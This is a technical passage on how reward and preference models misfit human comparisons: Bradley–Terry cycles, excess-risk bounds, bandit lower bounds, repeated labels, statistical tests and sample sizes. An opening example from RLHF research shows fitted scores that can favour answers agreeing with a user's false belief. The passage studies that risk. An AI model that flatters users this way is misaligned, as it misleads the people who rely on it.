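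Cycles can produce larger reversals. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) contains an example with four answers to a user who holds a false belief. Answers *a* and *b* agree with the user, while *c* and *d* correct the mistake. The sampling probabilities are 10% for *a*, 50% for *b*, 30% for *c* and 10% for *d*. People prefer *d* to *c* 94.4% of the time, but the best Bradley–Terry fit scores *c* 0.43 higher than *d* and predicts that people prefer *c* about 60% of the time.

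Answer b causes the reversal because it is the most common opponent. It loses to c 64% of the time but beats d 98% of the time, so c wins 54% of its comparisons against a random opponent and d wins only 43%.

The fit also reverses the comparison between the two groups. Over random pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, people favour the agreeing answer by an average log-odds of 0.32, but the fit gives agreeing answers an average score 0.07 lower than correcting ones. The error favours truthful answers here, but it could just as easily favour flattering ones in another case.

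Shapira and colleagues prove that the fit preserves the direction of such a preference if the average log-odds exceed the average error in the predicted probabilities divided by δ(1 − δ), where all true and predicted probabilities for pairs across the two groups lie between δ and 1 − δ. In the example, this threshold is almost 9, so the guarantee does not cover an advantage of 0.32. The threshold is so high because some of the preferences are nearly unanimous.

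### From triangle-curl to training loss and accuracy

The *excess logistic risk* of a model is its average training loss minus the lowest loss possible if every pair could have its own prediction. It equals the average KL misfit. Wills and colleagues bound it using the triangle-curl, the average squared sum of the log-odds around random triangles. If the scores are unrestricted,

lowest excess risk ≤ triangle-curl / 24

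The proof bounds the misfit on a pair by one eighth of the squared error in its log-odds. The scores that minimize the average squared error leave an error of one third of the triangle-curl, so their average misfit is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If the model can't represent those scores, the bound has an extra term, one eighth of the smallest average squared gap between the score differences the model can produce and those of the best scores. Wills and colleagues prove that a large enough neural network can make this term as small as desired when the best scores vary smoothly. A larger network doesn't change the triangle-curl term.

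There is also a lower bound. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ,

lowest excess risk ≥ δ² × triangle-curl / 6

For example, suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 75% of the time, and the sampling distribution draws all three options equally often. The triangle-curl is 2.41, so the lowest excess risk is between about 0.025 and 0.10. The best fit gives all three options the same score and has an excess risk of 0.087. The upper bound is 1/(4δ²) times the lower bound. This factor is 4 here but 2,500 when δ is 0.01, so the triangle-curl constrains the training loss much less tightly when people are nearly unanimous on some pairs.

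A bound on excess risk also limits the loss of accuracy, with ties counting one half. On a single pair, the model's accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most twice the error in its predicted probability. Pinsker's inequality bounds the error in the probability by the square root of half the KL misfit. Averaging over pairs then gives

loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess risk)

In the three-option cycle, this allows a loss of accuracy of 0.42. The tied scores actually lose 0.17, because their accuracy is 50% and the best possible is 67%. (These figures include independent draws that pick the same option twice.) Ranking A above B above C would lose only 0.11, since it predicts two of the three majority preferences correctly. So the scores with the lowest training loss are not the most accurate in the class.

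For DPO, accuracy measures how often training raises the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other answer's. Wills and colleagues point out that both probabilities can fall while the ratio rises, for example if the model moves towards a third answer. High accuracy therefore does not show that the model's own answers have improved.

### Richer features expose more disagreement

A reward model converts each answer into a list of features and scores those, so two answers with the same features get the same score. Dong and colleagues use this to split the excess risk into two parts. The *embedding loss* is the misfit caused by averaging preferences over answers that the features can't distinguish. The *agreement cost* is the misfit between those averages and the model's predictions. When the scores are unrestricted, the agreement cost is unavoidable only if the averaged preferences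 violate the Bradley–Terry form.

In their example, people prefer the first of three answers to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each two thirds of the time. With two binary features, all three answers are distinct and the embedding loss is zero. No scores fit this cycle, so the agreement cost is 0.038. With only the first feature, the first and third answers become indistinguishable. People prefer the second answer to one of them two thirds of the time and to the other one third of the time, which averages to one half. The averaged preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.038.

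An analyst who grouped answers by that one feature and then measured the violation of the Bradley–Terry form would find none, even though the disagreement would remain within the groups.

Dong and colleagues also prove a general lower bound on the excess risk. The first term is twice the average squared error in the probabilities caused by merging answers. The second is proportional to how often three random answers form a clear majority cycle when described only by their features, with less weight on cycles that include a near-unanimous pair. If each richer set of features keeps every distinction the previous one made, the first term cannot rise, and a lower bound on the frequency of cycles cannot fall. When they added features in experiments on synthetic preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose.

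They conclude that an intermediate number of features can be best, and total excess risk was often lowest there in their experiments. But the trade-off can't be the whole explanation when the features are nested, as they were in the synthetic data. A model with the richer features can still produce any scores it could produce with the coarse ones, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. In the three-answer example, it is exactly the same for both sets of features. If the measured total rises, richer features may have made a good fit harder to learn, and the likely causes are limited data, imperfect optimisation or restrictions on the scores.

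Training the features and the scores together doesn't necessarily find a good balance either. Dong and colleagues study a process that repeatedly refits the reward model and then shifts the sampling distribution towards high-scoring answers. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next. The process can settle only once all the answers still in the data have the same score, because any difference in scores would shift the distribution again.

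### Learners that choose their own data

The models so far learn from comparisons that somebody else selected. In a linear bandit, the learner chooses which options to try, and the problem can be hard even if the learner observes their values without noise. Suppose some linear function of d features is within e of V on every option. Optimising that function would lose at most 2e, but the learner has to find it.

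Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*, use Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem on the design of experiments to show that a learner can keep the loss to the order of e√d. A least-squares score is an average of the observed values, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the option being scored. The theorem guarantees that there is a sampling distribution for which these weights have an RMS of at most √d for every option. Errors of at most e in the linear model can then shift a fitted score by at most e√d. The fitted model's largest error is therefore at most e(1 + √d), and its decision loss is at most twice that.

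Uniform sampling is such a distribution in the 10-by-10 example, where d is 19. The bound on the largest error is 1.34, and the actual largest error is 0.81.

The factor of √d is unavoidable, up to a logarithm, if there are many more options than rounds. In the proof, one good option is hidden among k options.

1. Give each option d features, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d at random. The feature lists are then nearly perpendicular. For any two options, multiplying matching features and adding up the products gives a total close to zero. Some choice of signs keeps all these totals within c = 2√(log k / d) of zero.
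2. Pick one option at random and make it worth e/c. Make all the others worth 0.
3. Take the linear function whose weights are the good option's features multiplied by e/c. It scores the good option correctly and gives every other option a score within e of 0, so the sup-norm distance is at most e.

This linear function ranks the good option first if c is below 1, so optimising it would lose nothing. But the learner doesn't know its weights. Trying a bad option reveals a value of 0, which rules out that option and gives no clue about where the good one is. On average, the learner has to try about half of the options, and until it succeeds it loses e/c per round, or

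(e/2) √(d / log k)

With a million options and 4,096 features, this is about 8.6e per round, more than four times the 2e that optimising the nearest function could lose. The construction also helps explain why gap-adjusted guarantees need a small ρ. In it, every error is at most c times the option's gap, so ρ is at most c, which is of order 1/√d, ignoring the logarithm.

A learner that can try every option can bring its loss per round towards zero by ignoring the features and keeping a separate average for each option. With k options, the loss per round falls at a rate of roughly √(k / number of rounds). This works for the 100 options in the 10-by-10 example, but not for answers to an open-ended question, because there are far too many to try.

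A different measure of misspecification helps when the options change from round to round. In a contextual bandit, each round starts with a context, such as a user's question, and the learner chooses from that round's menu. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2020) squares the model's largest error on each menu, averages over rounds and takes the square root. The paper's algorithm has a long-run loss per round at most of the order of this root-mean-square error times √d, and it doesn't need to know the misspecification in advance. Related guarantees replace √d with √K when each menu has K options, which is better if K is less than d.

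Averaging over contexts makes a large difference when the model fails only on unusual questions. If its largest error is 1 on 1% of the menus and it is exact on the rest, the uniform misspecification is 1 but the average misspecification is 0.1. The guarantee still uses the largest error within each menu, so it doesn't extend to models whose error over the options is small only in RMS.

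## What finite comparison data can reveal about each distance

An analyst estimating a structural distance has only a finite list of comparisons, not V or the true preference probabilities. Some distances would stay unknown even if the list were infinite, because different value functions can produce the same comparisons.

### What comparisons identify

If people never make mistakes, their comparisons reveal only the order of the options. That order determines the rank distance, but not the sup-norm or RMS distance. In the 10-by-10 example, error-free comparisons show that no additive function fits. But the comparisons would be the same if the good options were worth 0.0005 instead of 0.5, which would make the sup-norm and RMS distances 1,000 times smaller.

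When choices are noisy and the analyst knows the link function, the win rates determine V up to a constant. If the link function is unknown, the same data can fit two value functions at different distances from the model's assumptions.

Suppose a survey compares each flat only with a single reference flat. Size s and quality q each run from 1 to 3, and the reference flat has s = q = 1. People prefer a flat to the reference with probability sq/(1 + sq). Two different models fit these probabilities exactly.

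- The logarithmic account: a flat is worth log s + log q, and the link is logistic. V is additive, so every distance from the additive class is zero.
- The product account: a flat is worth sq, and an advantage of t wins with probability (1 + t)/(2 + t). The sup-norm distance is 1, as calculated earlier for this function.

Comparisons between other flats can distinguish the logarithmic account from the product account, but more comparisons with the reference flat can't. If one flat has sq = 2 and another has sq = 3, people should prefer the better one 60% of the time on the logarithmic account and 67% of the time on the product account.

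If the logarithmic account is true and the analyst uses the other link, the data appear to violate the structural assumptions. The win rates then give an advantage of 1 for a flat with sq = 2 over the reference, 0.5 for sq = 3 over sq = 2, and 2 for sq = 3 over the reference. Since 1 + 0.5 is not 2, the analyst would wrongly conclude that no single score explains the comparisons.

Careless answers have a similar effect. Suppose each of two attributes adds 3 to an option's value, so the four combinations are worth 0, 3, 3 and 6, and the link is logistic. If people answer at random 10% of the time, the log-odds of choosing each better option over the worst one fall from 3, 3 and 6 to about 2.28, 2.28 and 2.90. An analyst who treats these log-odds as values finds a sup-norm distance of 0.42 from the additive class, all of it due to careless answers.

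Comparison data also can't show whether the Bradley–Terry model holds for pairs that nobody compared. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* points out that no test can tell, because changing an unobserved pair's probability doesn't change the data. Pukdee and colleagues' definition of Bradley–Terry data requires the model to fit only the pairs that occur in the data. A violation can appear only when the compared pairs form loops, so some survey designs can't reveal one at all. For example, if people compare 99 answers with one reference answer and never with each other, Bradley–Terry scores fit any win rates strictly between 0 and 1.

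### Why the squared distance needs repeated labels

Suppose every preference in one population is a coin toss, so each option beats every other 50% of the time and equal Bradley–Terry scores fit perfectly. In a second population, everyone agrees about every pair, but a separate coin toss for each pair decided in advance which option they all prefer. With many options, the second population's preferences contain many cycles and are far from any Bradley–Terry model.

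If the analyst collects one label per pair, both populations produce a list of independent coin tosses, so no statistical method can tell them apart, however many options there are. With two labels per pair, they are easy to tell apart. The two labels always agree in the unanimous population, but only half the time in the other one, where the chance that they agree on all of 20 pairs is about one in a million.

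Repeated labels also make it possible to estimate the size of a violation. Let p be the true probability that people prefer x to y, and q the model's prediction. Let a be 1 if x wins a comparison and 0 if it loses. The average of (a − q)² is

(p − q)² + p(1 − p)

The squared error of a single label, (a − q)², includes label noise as well as the model's error. If p and q are both one half, it is always 0.25, although the model is exactly right. With a second, independent label b, the analyst can use the product (a − q)(b − q) instead. Its average is (p − q)² because the noise in the two labels is independent.

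Each label has to come from a different, randomly chosen member of the population. Someone who answers the same question twice will usually repeat the first answer, which makes the population look more unanimous than it is.

One label per pair can be enough with further assumptions. For example, if win rates change smoothly with the features of the options, labels on similar pairs can stand in for repeated labels on the same pair. The conclusion then depends on the smoothness assumption.

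Log-odds are harder to estimate than probabilities. The average of any statistic computed from k labels on a pair is a polynomial in the preference probability p, but log-odds are not a polynomial in p, and they grow without limit as p approaches 1. So no fixed number of labels gives an unbiased estimate. This is a practical obstacle for HodgeRank and for triangle-curl, the average squared sum of log-odds around random triangles. The finite-sample results of Wills and colleagues bound the loss of a fitted model, and triangle-curl is one of the terms in the bound. Bounding that loss is a different task from estimating triangle-curl.

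We can, however, estimate a lower bound on triangle-curl. Suppose we collect one label on each pair among three answers, and let pᵢⱼ be the probability that answer i beats answer j. The labels form a cycle in one direction with probability p₁₂p₂₃p₃₁ and in the other with probability p₂₁p₃₂p₁₃. The difference between these two probabilities, D, is zero exactly when the log-odds around the triangle sum to zero.

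An analyst can collect one set of labels on a triangle and score it 1 for a cycle in one direction, −1 for a cycle in the other, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is D, the difference between the probabilities of the two cycles. If the analyst collects a second set of labels on the same triangle and multiplies the two scores, the expected product is D². Averaging these products over random triangles estimates the mean of D². Triangle-curl is at least four times that mean, because the two probabilities add up to at most 1, which makes their log ratio at least 2|D| in absolute value.

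The bound can be very loose. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 75% of the time, D is 0.41 and the bound for that triangle is 0.66, while its squared curl is 10.9.

### A test for the Bradley–Terry model

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* develops the idea of repeated labels into a full statistical test. Bradley–Terry–Luce is another name for the Bradley–Terry model. The paper measures the distance to the nearest table of Bradley–Terry probabilities with the Frobenius norm, the same root of summed squared gaps as before. Dividing this distance by the number of options, n, gives roughly an RMS error in probability.

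To avoid searching for the nearest table, the test uses a random walk. A walker at option i picks an opponent j at random and moves there with a probability proportional to the chance that people prefer j to i. In the long run, the walker spends a share πᵢ of the time at option i. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, these shares are proportional to the options' positive scores, and every pair satisfies

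(πᵢ + πⱼ) × P(j beats i) = πⱼ

The test estimates the shares from the data, squares each pair's deviation from this equation, and sums the squares over all pairs. Each square includes a term in the squared probability that j beats i. If j wins Z of k comparisons with i, the test estimates this squared probability by Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)), which is unbiased but needs at least two labels for the pair. The analyst rejects the model if the total exceeds a threshold.

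When people compare every pair k times, the smallest violation that a test can reliably detect is of order

1/√(nk)

"Reliably" means that the worst-case probabilities of a false alarm and a missed violation add up to at most one half. The paper proves that its test achieves this order and that no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The result assumes that the comparison probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1.

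With k fixed at 2, the smallest detectable violation still shrinks as n grows, even though two labels give very little information about any single pair. The test pools weak evidence across pairs, so it doesn't need to estimate individual probabilities accurately. The paper's guarantees also hold for a suitable random selection of pairs, which requires a total number of comparisons of order kn log n, matching the number needed to estimate the scores.

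The proof of the lower limit shows what kind of violation is hardest to find. It starts with every preference at 50%, splits the options into two halves, and matches each option with a hidden partner in the other half. It then shifts the preference between partners by η and leaves all other pairs at 50%. A test can't reliably detect the matching unless η is at least of order 1/√k. Since each option has only one altered pair, the RMS violation is of order η/√n, which gives the limit of 1/√(nk). The RMS violation can therefore be tiny while the error on the altered pairs is substantial.

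The paper also constructs violations of order 1/√n that make the random-walk scores rank two options opposite to their average win rates. With k fixed, the detection limit is also of order 1/√n, so a violation that a test can barely detect can change a ranking. The reversal is mild, though, because the two options' average win rates differ by only about 0.01/n.

The theory doesn't give a usable numerical threshold, so the paper estimates one in two ways. One is to simulate data from random Bradley–Terry models and take the 95th percentile of the test statistic. The other is to shuffle the real data by finding cycles of results and reversing them, since the Bradley–Terry model makes a cycle equally likely in both directions. In simulations with 10 to 100 options, the two thresholds were close.

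The test rejected the model for most of the periods examined in one-day cricket matches between eight national teams from 1999 to 2017, partly because a single score per team can't represent home advantage. The model fitted American football much better over a few recent seasons, but the test rejected it when the data went back further, plausibly because teams' strengths had changed. Similarly, if developers pool preference labels collected under different instructions or from changing groups of annotators, a test may reject Bradley–Terry even if it held within each batch.

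Makur and Singh extend the test to generalised Thurstone models, which allow other link functions, and find the same limit of order 1/√(nk) when people compare every pair. Their error guarantees hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, so an analyst can repeat the test as comparisons arrive. But the analyst must specify the link in advance, and a rejection could mean that the link is wrong, that no single score explains the preferences, or both.

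### Measuring a linear model's misfit without learning the model

An analyst can sometimes estimate how well the best linear model would fit, even with far too little data to learn that model. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, consider examples with d features and a noisy numerical label. They assume that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or that the analyst knows their covariances and can transform them to that form. About √d examples are then enough to estimate the share of the labels' variance that the best linear function explains, while finding a function close to the best one takes on the order of d examples. Both figures are optimal up to constant factors.

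A short calculation shows why this is possible. Suppose each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The best weight on a feature is then the average of the feature times the label, and the explained variance is the sum of the squared weights. Take two independent examples with feature lists x and x′ and labels y and y′. The product

y y′ (x₁x′₁ + x₂x′₂ + … + x_dx′_d)

averages exactly that sum. One such product is very noisy, with a standard deviation of about √d if the labels have variance 1. But m examples form about m²/2 pairs, and averaging over all of them reduces this noise to about √(2d)/m. With 10,000 normally distributed features and a linear model that explains half the variance, 1,000 examples give the explained share to within about 0.15. With so few examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, so least squares can't even identify the weights.

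It is often reasonable to assume that the features' covariances are known, because an analyst who chooses which options to show people knows them. The unexplained variance includes the noise in the labels as well as the squared structural distance. Repeated labels solve this problem too. If two people rate the same option independently, the covariance of their ratings is the variance of V, and subtracting the explained variance from it leaves the squared distance.

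This method needs numerical ratings because the average of a binary win-or-loss label is not linear in the value difference. Kong and Valiant's version for binary labels estimates the error rate of the best linear classifier from a similar number of examples, but it relies on a specific model of how the labels arise.

### One unsampled option can hide the largest error

No method of this kind works for the sup-norm without further assumptions. On a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, the 10-by-10 example has a million options. An alternative value function, V′, gives the double-top option a value of 1 instead of 0 and agrees with V everywhere else. V′ is exactly additive, because each top level adds 0.5. So the sup-norm distance from the additive class is 0.25 for V and zero for V′.

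Suppose the analyst collects 100,000 comparisons between options drawn uniformly. This involves 200,000 draws, and the probability that none of them is the double-top option is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.82

When that happens, V and V′ produce the same data with the same probabilities, so any method gives the same answer for both. That answer can't be within 0.125 of both zero and 0.25. The method's probabilities of being wrong by at least 0.125 on V and on V′ therefore add up to at least 0.82, so at least one of them is 0.41 or more.

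The argument holds for any option that the sampling distribution rarely draws, and the potential error grows with the size of the change in that option's value. No statistical method can help, because the data contain no information about the option.

The double-top option beats an ordinary option half of the time under V and 73% of the time under V′. To tell these rates apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the analyst needs about 45 comparisons between the double-top option and an ordinary one. Uniform sampling would take about 22 million comparisons to produce that many.

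Learners that choose their own data face a similar problem. In *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan consider algorithms whose total loss over T rounds grows only as d√T, up to logarithmic factors, whenever value is exactly linear in d features. They prove that every such algorithm has loss proportional to T on some problem where a single option departs from linearity.

The proof uses a linear problem with about √T options. An algorithm with such a low loss can try bad options only about √T times in total, so it tries at least one of them only a few times. If that option's value is then raised until it is the best, the algorithm has too little data on it to detect the change and usually keeps choosing something worse. The algorithm is efficient because it uses the linear model to skip options with low predicted values, which is also why it misses the exception.

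Ghosh and colleagues also propose testing for linearity before relying on it. Their algorithm samples d + 1 options, fits a linear model to d of them and checks its prediction for the remaining one. If the prediction fails, the algorithm ignores the features and learns about each option separately. They prove that this works when the deviation from linearity is widespread enough that most choices of d + 1 options would reveal it. If only one option among many deviates, the test will probably miss it.

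### How smoothness helps

If nearby options must have similar errors, a large error can't be confined to a single point. Suppose each option has k attributes scaled from 0 to 1 and the sampling distribution is uniform. Let h be the model's error, and assume that between any two options it changes by at most L times their largest difference on any attribute. Then the largest error e and the RMS error ε are related as follows.

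1. At some option, h has size e. Within a distance of e/(2L) from that option, h is still at least e/2 in size.
2. Even if the option is in a corner, these neighbours fill a volume of at least (e/(2L))^k.
3. They therefore contribute at least (e/2)² × (e/(2L))^k to the expected squared error, ε².

(This assumes that e is at most 2L. If it is larger, the error is at least e/2 everywhere.) Solving for e gives

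e ≤ 2 L^(k/(k+2)) ε^(2/(k+2))

So the largest error is at most of order (RMS error)^(2/(k + 2)). This power can't be improved in general, because a pyramid-shaped error reaches the same order. The bound becomes almost useless with many attributes, as these figures for L = 1 show.

| Attributes, k | Bound on the largest error if the RMS error is 0.01 | RMS error needed to guarantee a largest error of 0.1 |
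|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.00000002 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 4 × 10⁻⁶⁷ |

The bound is consistent with the grid example. When the m levels of each attribute are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the least-squares error jumps by almost 1 between the double-top option and its neighbours, so L is about m. The RMS error ε is about 1/m. With two attributes, the bound is therefore 2√(Lε), or about 2 for every m, which is above the actual error of almost 1.

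The data also can't fully check the smoothness assumption, since an unsampled option can break it. The assumption is hard to defend for written answers, because adding "not" to a medical instruction barely changes the text but can make the advice lethal.

Even for smooth functions, noise makes the maximum harder to estimate than the root-mean-square (RMS) size. *On estimation of the L_r norm of a regression function* (Lepski, Nemirovski and Spokoiny, 1999) studies noisy observations of a smooth function of one variable. If the function's slope is bounded, the error in estimating its RMS size from n observations shrinks like n^(−2/5). The error in estimating its maximum shrinks only like n^(−1/3), up to a logarithm, which is no faster than for learning the whole function. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 100,000 observations for the RMS size and a million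 for the maximum.

Estimating the average absolute value is almost as hard as estimating the whole function, with only a logarithmic improvement. The average square is easier to estimate. Because a square is a polynomial, products of independent noisy observations can estimate it without bias, as they did with repeated labels.

### Sample sizes for rank distance

For one model chosen in advance, the rank distance is easy to estimate if the labels are free of noise. The analyst draws pairs from the sampling distribution, asks which option is better and counts how often the model disagrees. Hoeffding's inequality says that the share of disagreements among n pairs differs from the rank distance by more than t with probability at most

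2e^(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, 738 pairs are enough to get within 5 percentage points, and about 18,400 are enough to get within 1 point. These numbers don't depend on the number of options or features.

Greater precision may be necessary if the system will optimise the model. The model's estimate of the win rate of best-of-N can be wrong by up to N times the rank distance. To guarantee an error below 5 points with N = 100, the rank distance must be at most 0.05%. To confirm that, the analyst would need to see about 6,000 pairs without a disagreement.

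Label noise makes such a run practically impossible. Suppose each label contradicts the true order with probability η, and the rank distance is δ. The model then disagrees with the labels at a rate of

η + (1 − 2η)δ

If η is 25% and δ is 10%, the observed rate is 30%. An analyst who knows η can solve for δ, but needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels for the same precision, or four times as many here. Overestimating η by 1 percentage point lowers the estimate of δ by about 1.7 points.

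If the noise rate η is known and the same for every pair, it is better to label many pairs once than to take majority votes on fewer pairs. When η is 25%, a majority vote of five labels is still wrong 10% of the time. Majority voting then needs about eight times as many labels as noise-free data would, compared with four times for single labels. Estimating squared distance, however, requires repeated labels of the same pair.

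In practice, noise varies across pairs because people are less consistent when two options are nearly equal. If people prefer one option 50.1% of the time, identifying it with 95% confidence takes about 680,000 labels on that pair alone. If many pairs are this close, no realistic dataset is large enough to determine the rank distance. Mistakes on such pairs usually matter little, so it can be more sensible to report the gap between the model's accuracy and the best possible accuracy, which gives near-ties almost no weight.

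Estimating the structural distance also requires minimising over a whole class of models, and the model that fits a sample best usually looks better on that sample than it really is. As an extreme case, suppose a fair coin decides every preference, so no model can predict new pairs better than chance. With 1,000 features and 2,000 pairs, there is still a 50% chance that some linear model fits every recorded preference, provided that the feature differences have no special alignment. The smallest disagreement in the sample would then be zero.

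The usual remedy is to choose the model on some pairs and test it on others. Its disagreement on the new pairs estimates its own rank distance, which can't be smaller than the structural distance. The smallest disagreement in the original sample is, on average, no larger than the structural distance, so on average the two figures bracket it. But finding the smallest disagreement exactly is NP-hard in general, and a search that stops early may make the lower figure too large.

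Estimating the minimum accurately for linear models with d features generally requires a number of pairs proportional to d, whereas a fixed number is enough for one model.

### Comparing what the optimised system selects

An analyst can check whether optimisation has gone wrong more directly, without estimating any structural distance, by optimising the model, drawing options from the resulting policy and asking people to compare them with options from the original sampling distribution. The share of comparisons that the policy's options win estimates its true win rate, again to within 5 points with 738 comparisons. This estimate doesn't depend on the link function or the structural assumption.

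On the 1,000-by-1,000 grid, the least-squares additive model always leads to the double-top option, which is the one that needs checking. This makes it easy to collect the roughly 45 comparisons that can separate V from V′, whereas uniform sampling would need 22 million comparisons to yield as many.

Mixing the two sources of options also helps. If half of the draws come from the sampling distribution and half from the policy, neither distribution's density is more than twice the mixture's. The policy's mean error is therefore at most √2 times the RMS error under the mixture, by the change-of-measure bound. In the 10-by-10 example, the RMS error of the least-squares fit is 0.09 under uniform sampling but 0.58 under the mixture. The bound on the policy's error is 0.815, and the true error is 0.81.

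Comparisons sampled from the policy's own outputs can miss two kinds of failure. Rare disasters may not appear in the sample. If the policy gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 draws, the analyst needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing one. The policy also never selects excellent options that the model badly underrates, so the analyst can't learn from these comparisons how much better the system could have done.

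Adaptive sampling can reduce the second problem by keeping several candidates under consideration. In *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) aim to find every option whose value is within ε of the best, for uses such as drug discovery, where the top candidate may later fail for other reasons. Their algorithm works in phases and can choose measurements by how well they distinguish pairs of options, instead of estimating each option separately. They also bound the number of measurements it needs when the linear model is only approximately right. But the algorithm still uses the features to decide what to measure, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding a single exceptional option among millions.

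Targeted comparisons describe only the current policy. If developers add them to the training data, the model and the option it favours change, so they have to check again. In the 10-by-10 example, refitting the additive model to the half-and-half mixture removes the double-top option's high score, but the new fit gives about 0.051 to ordinary options, 0.046 to single-top options and 0.041 to the double-top option. A system that optimises these scores now picks an ordinary option, which is also worth nothing, and again loses 0.5. The new comparisons reveal the error, but correcting it here requires adding a feature for the combination of the two top levels.
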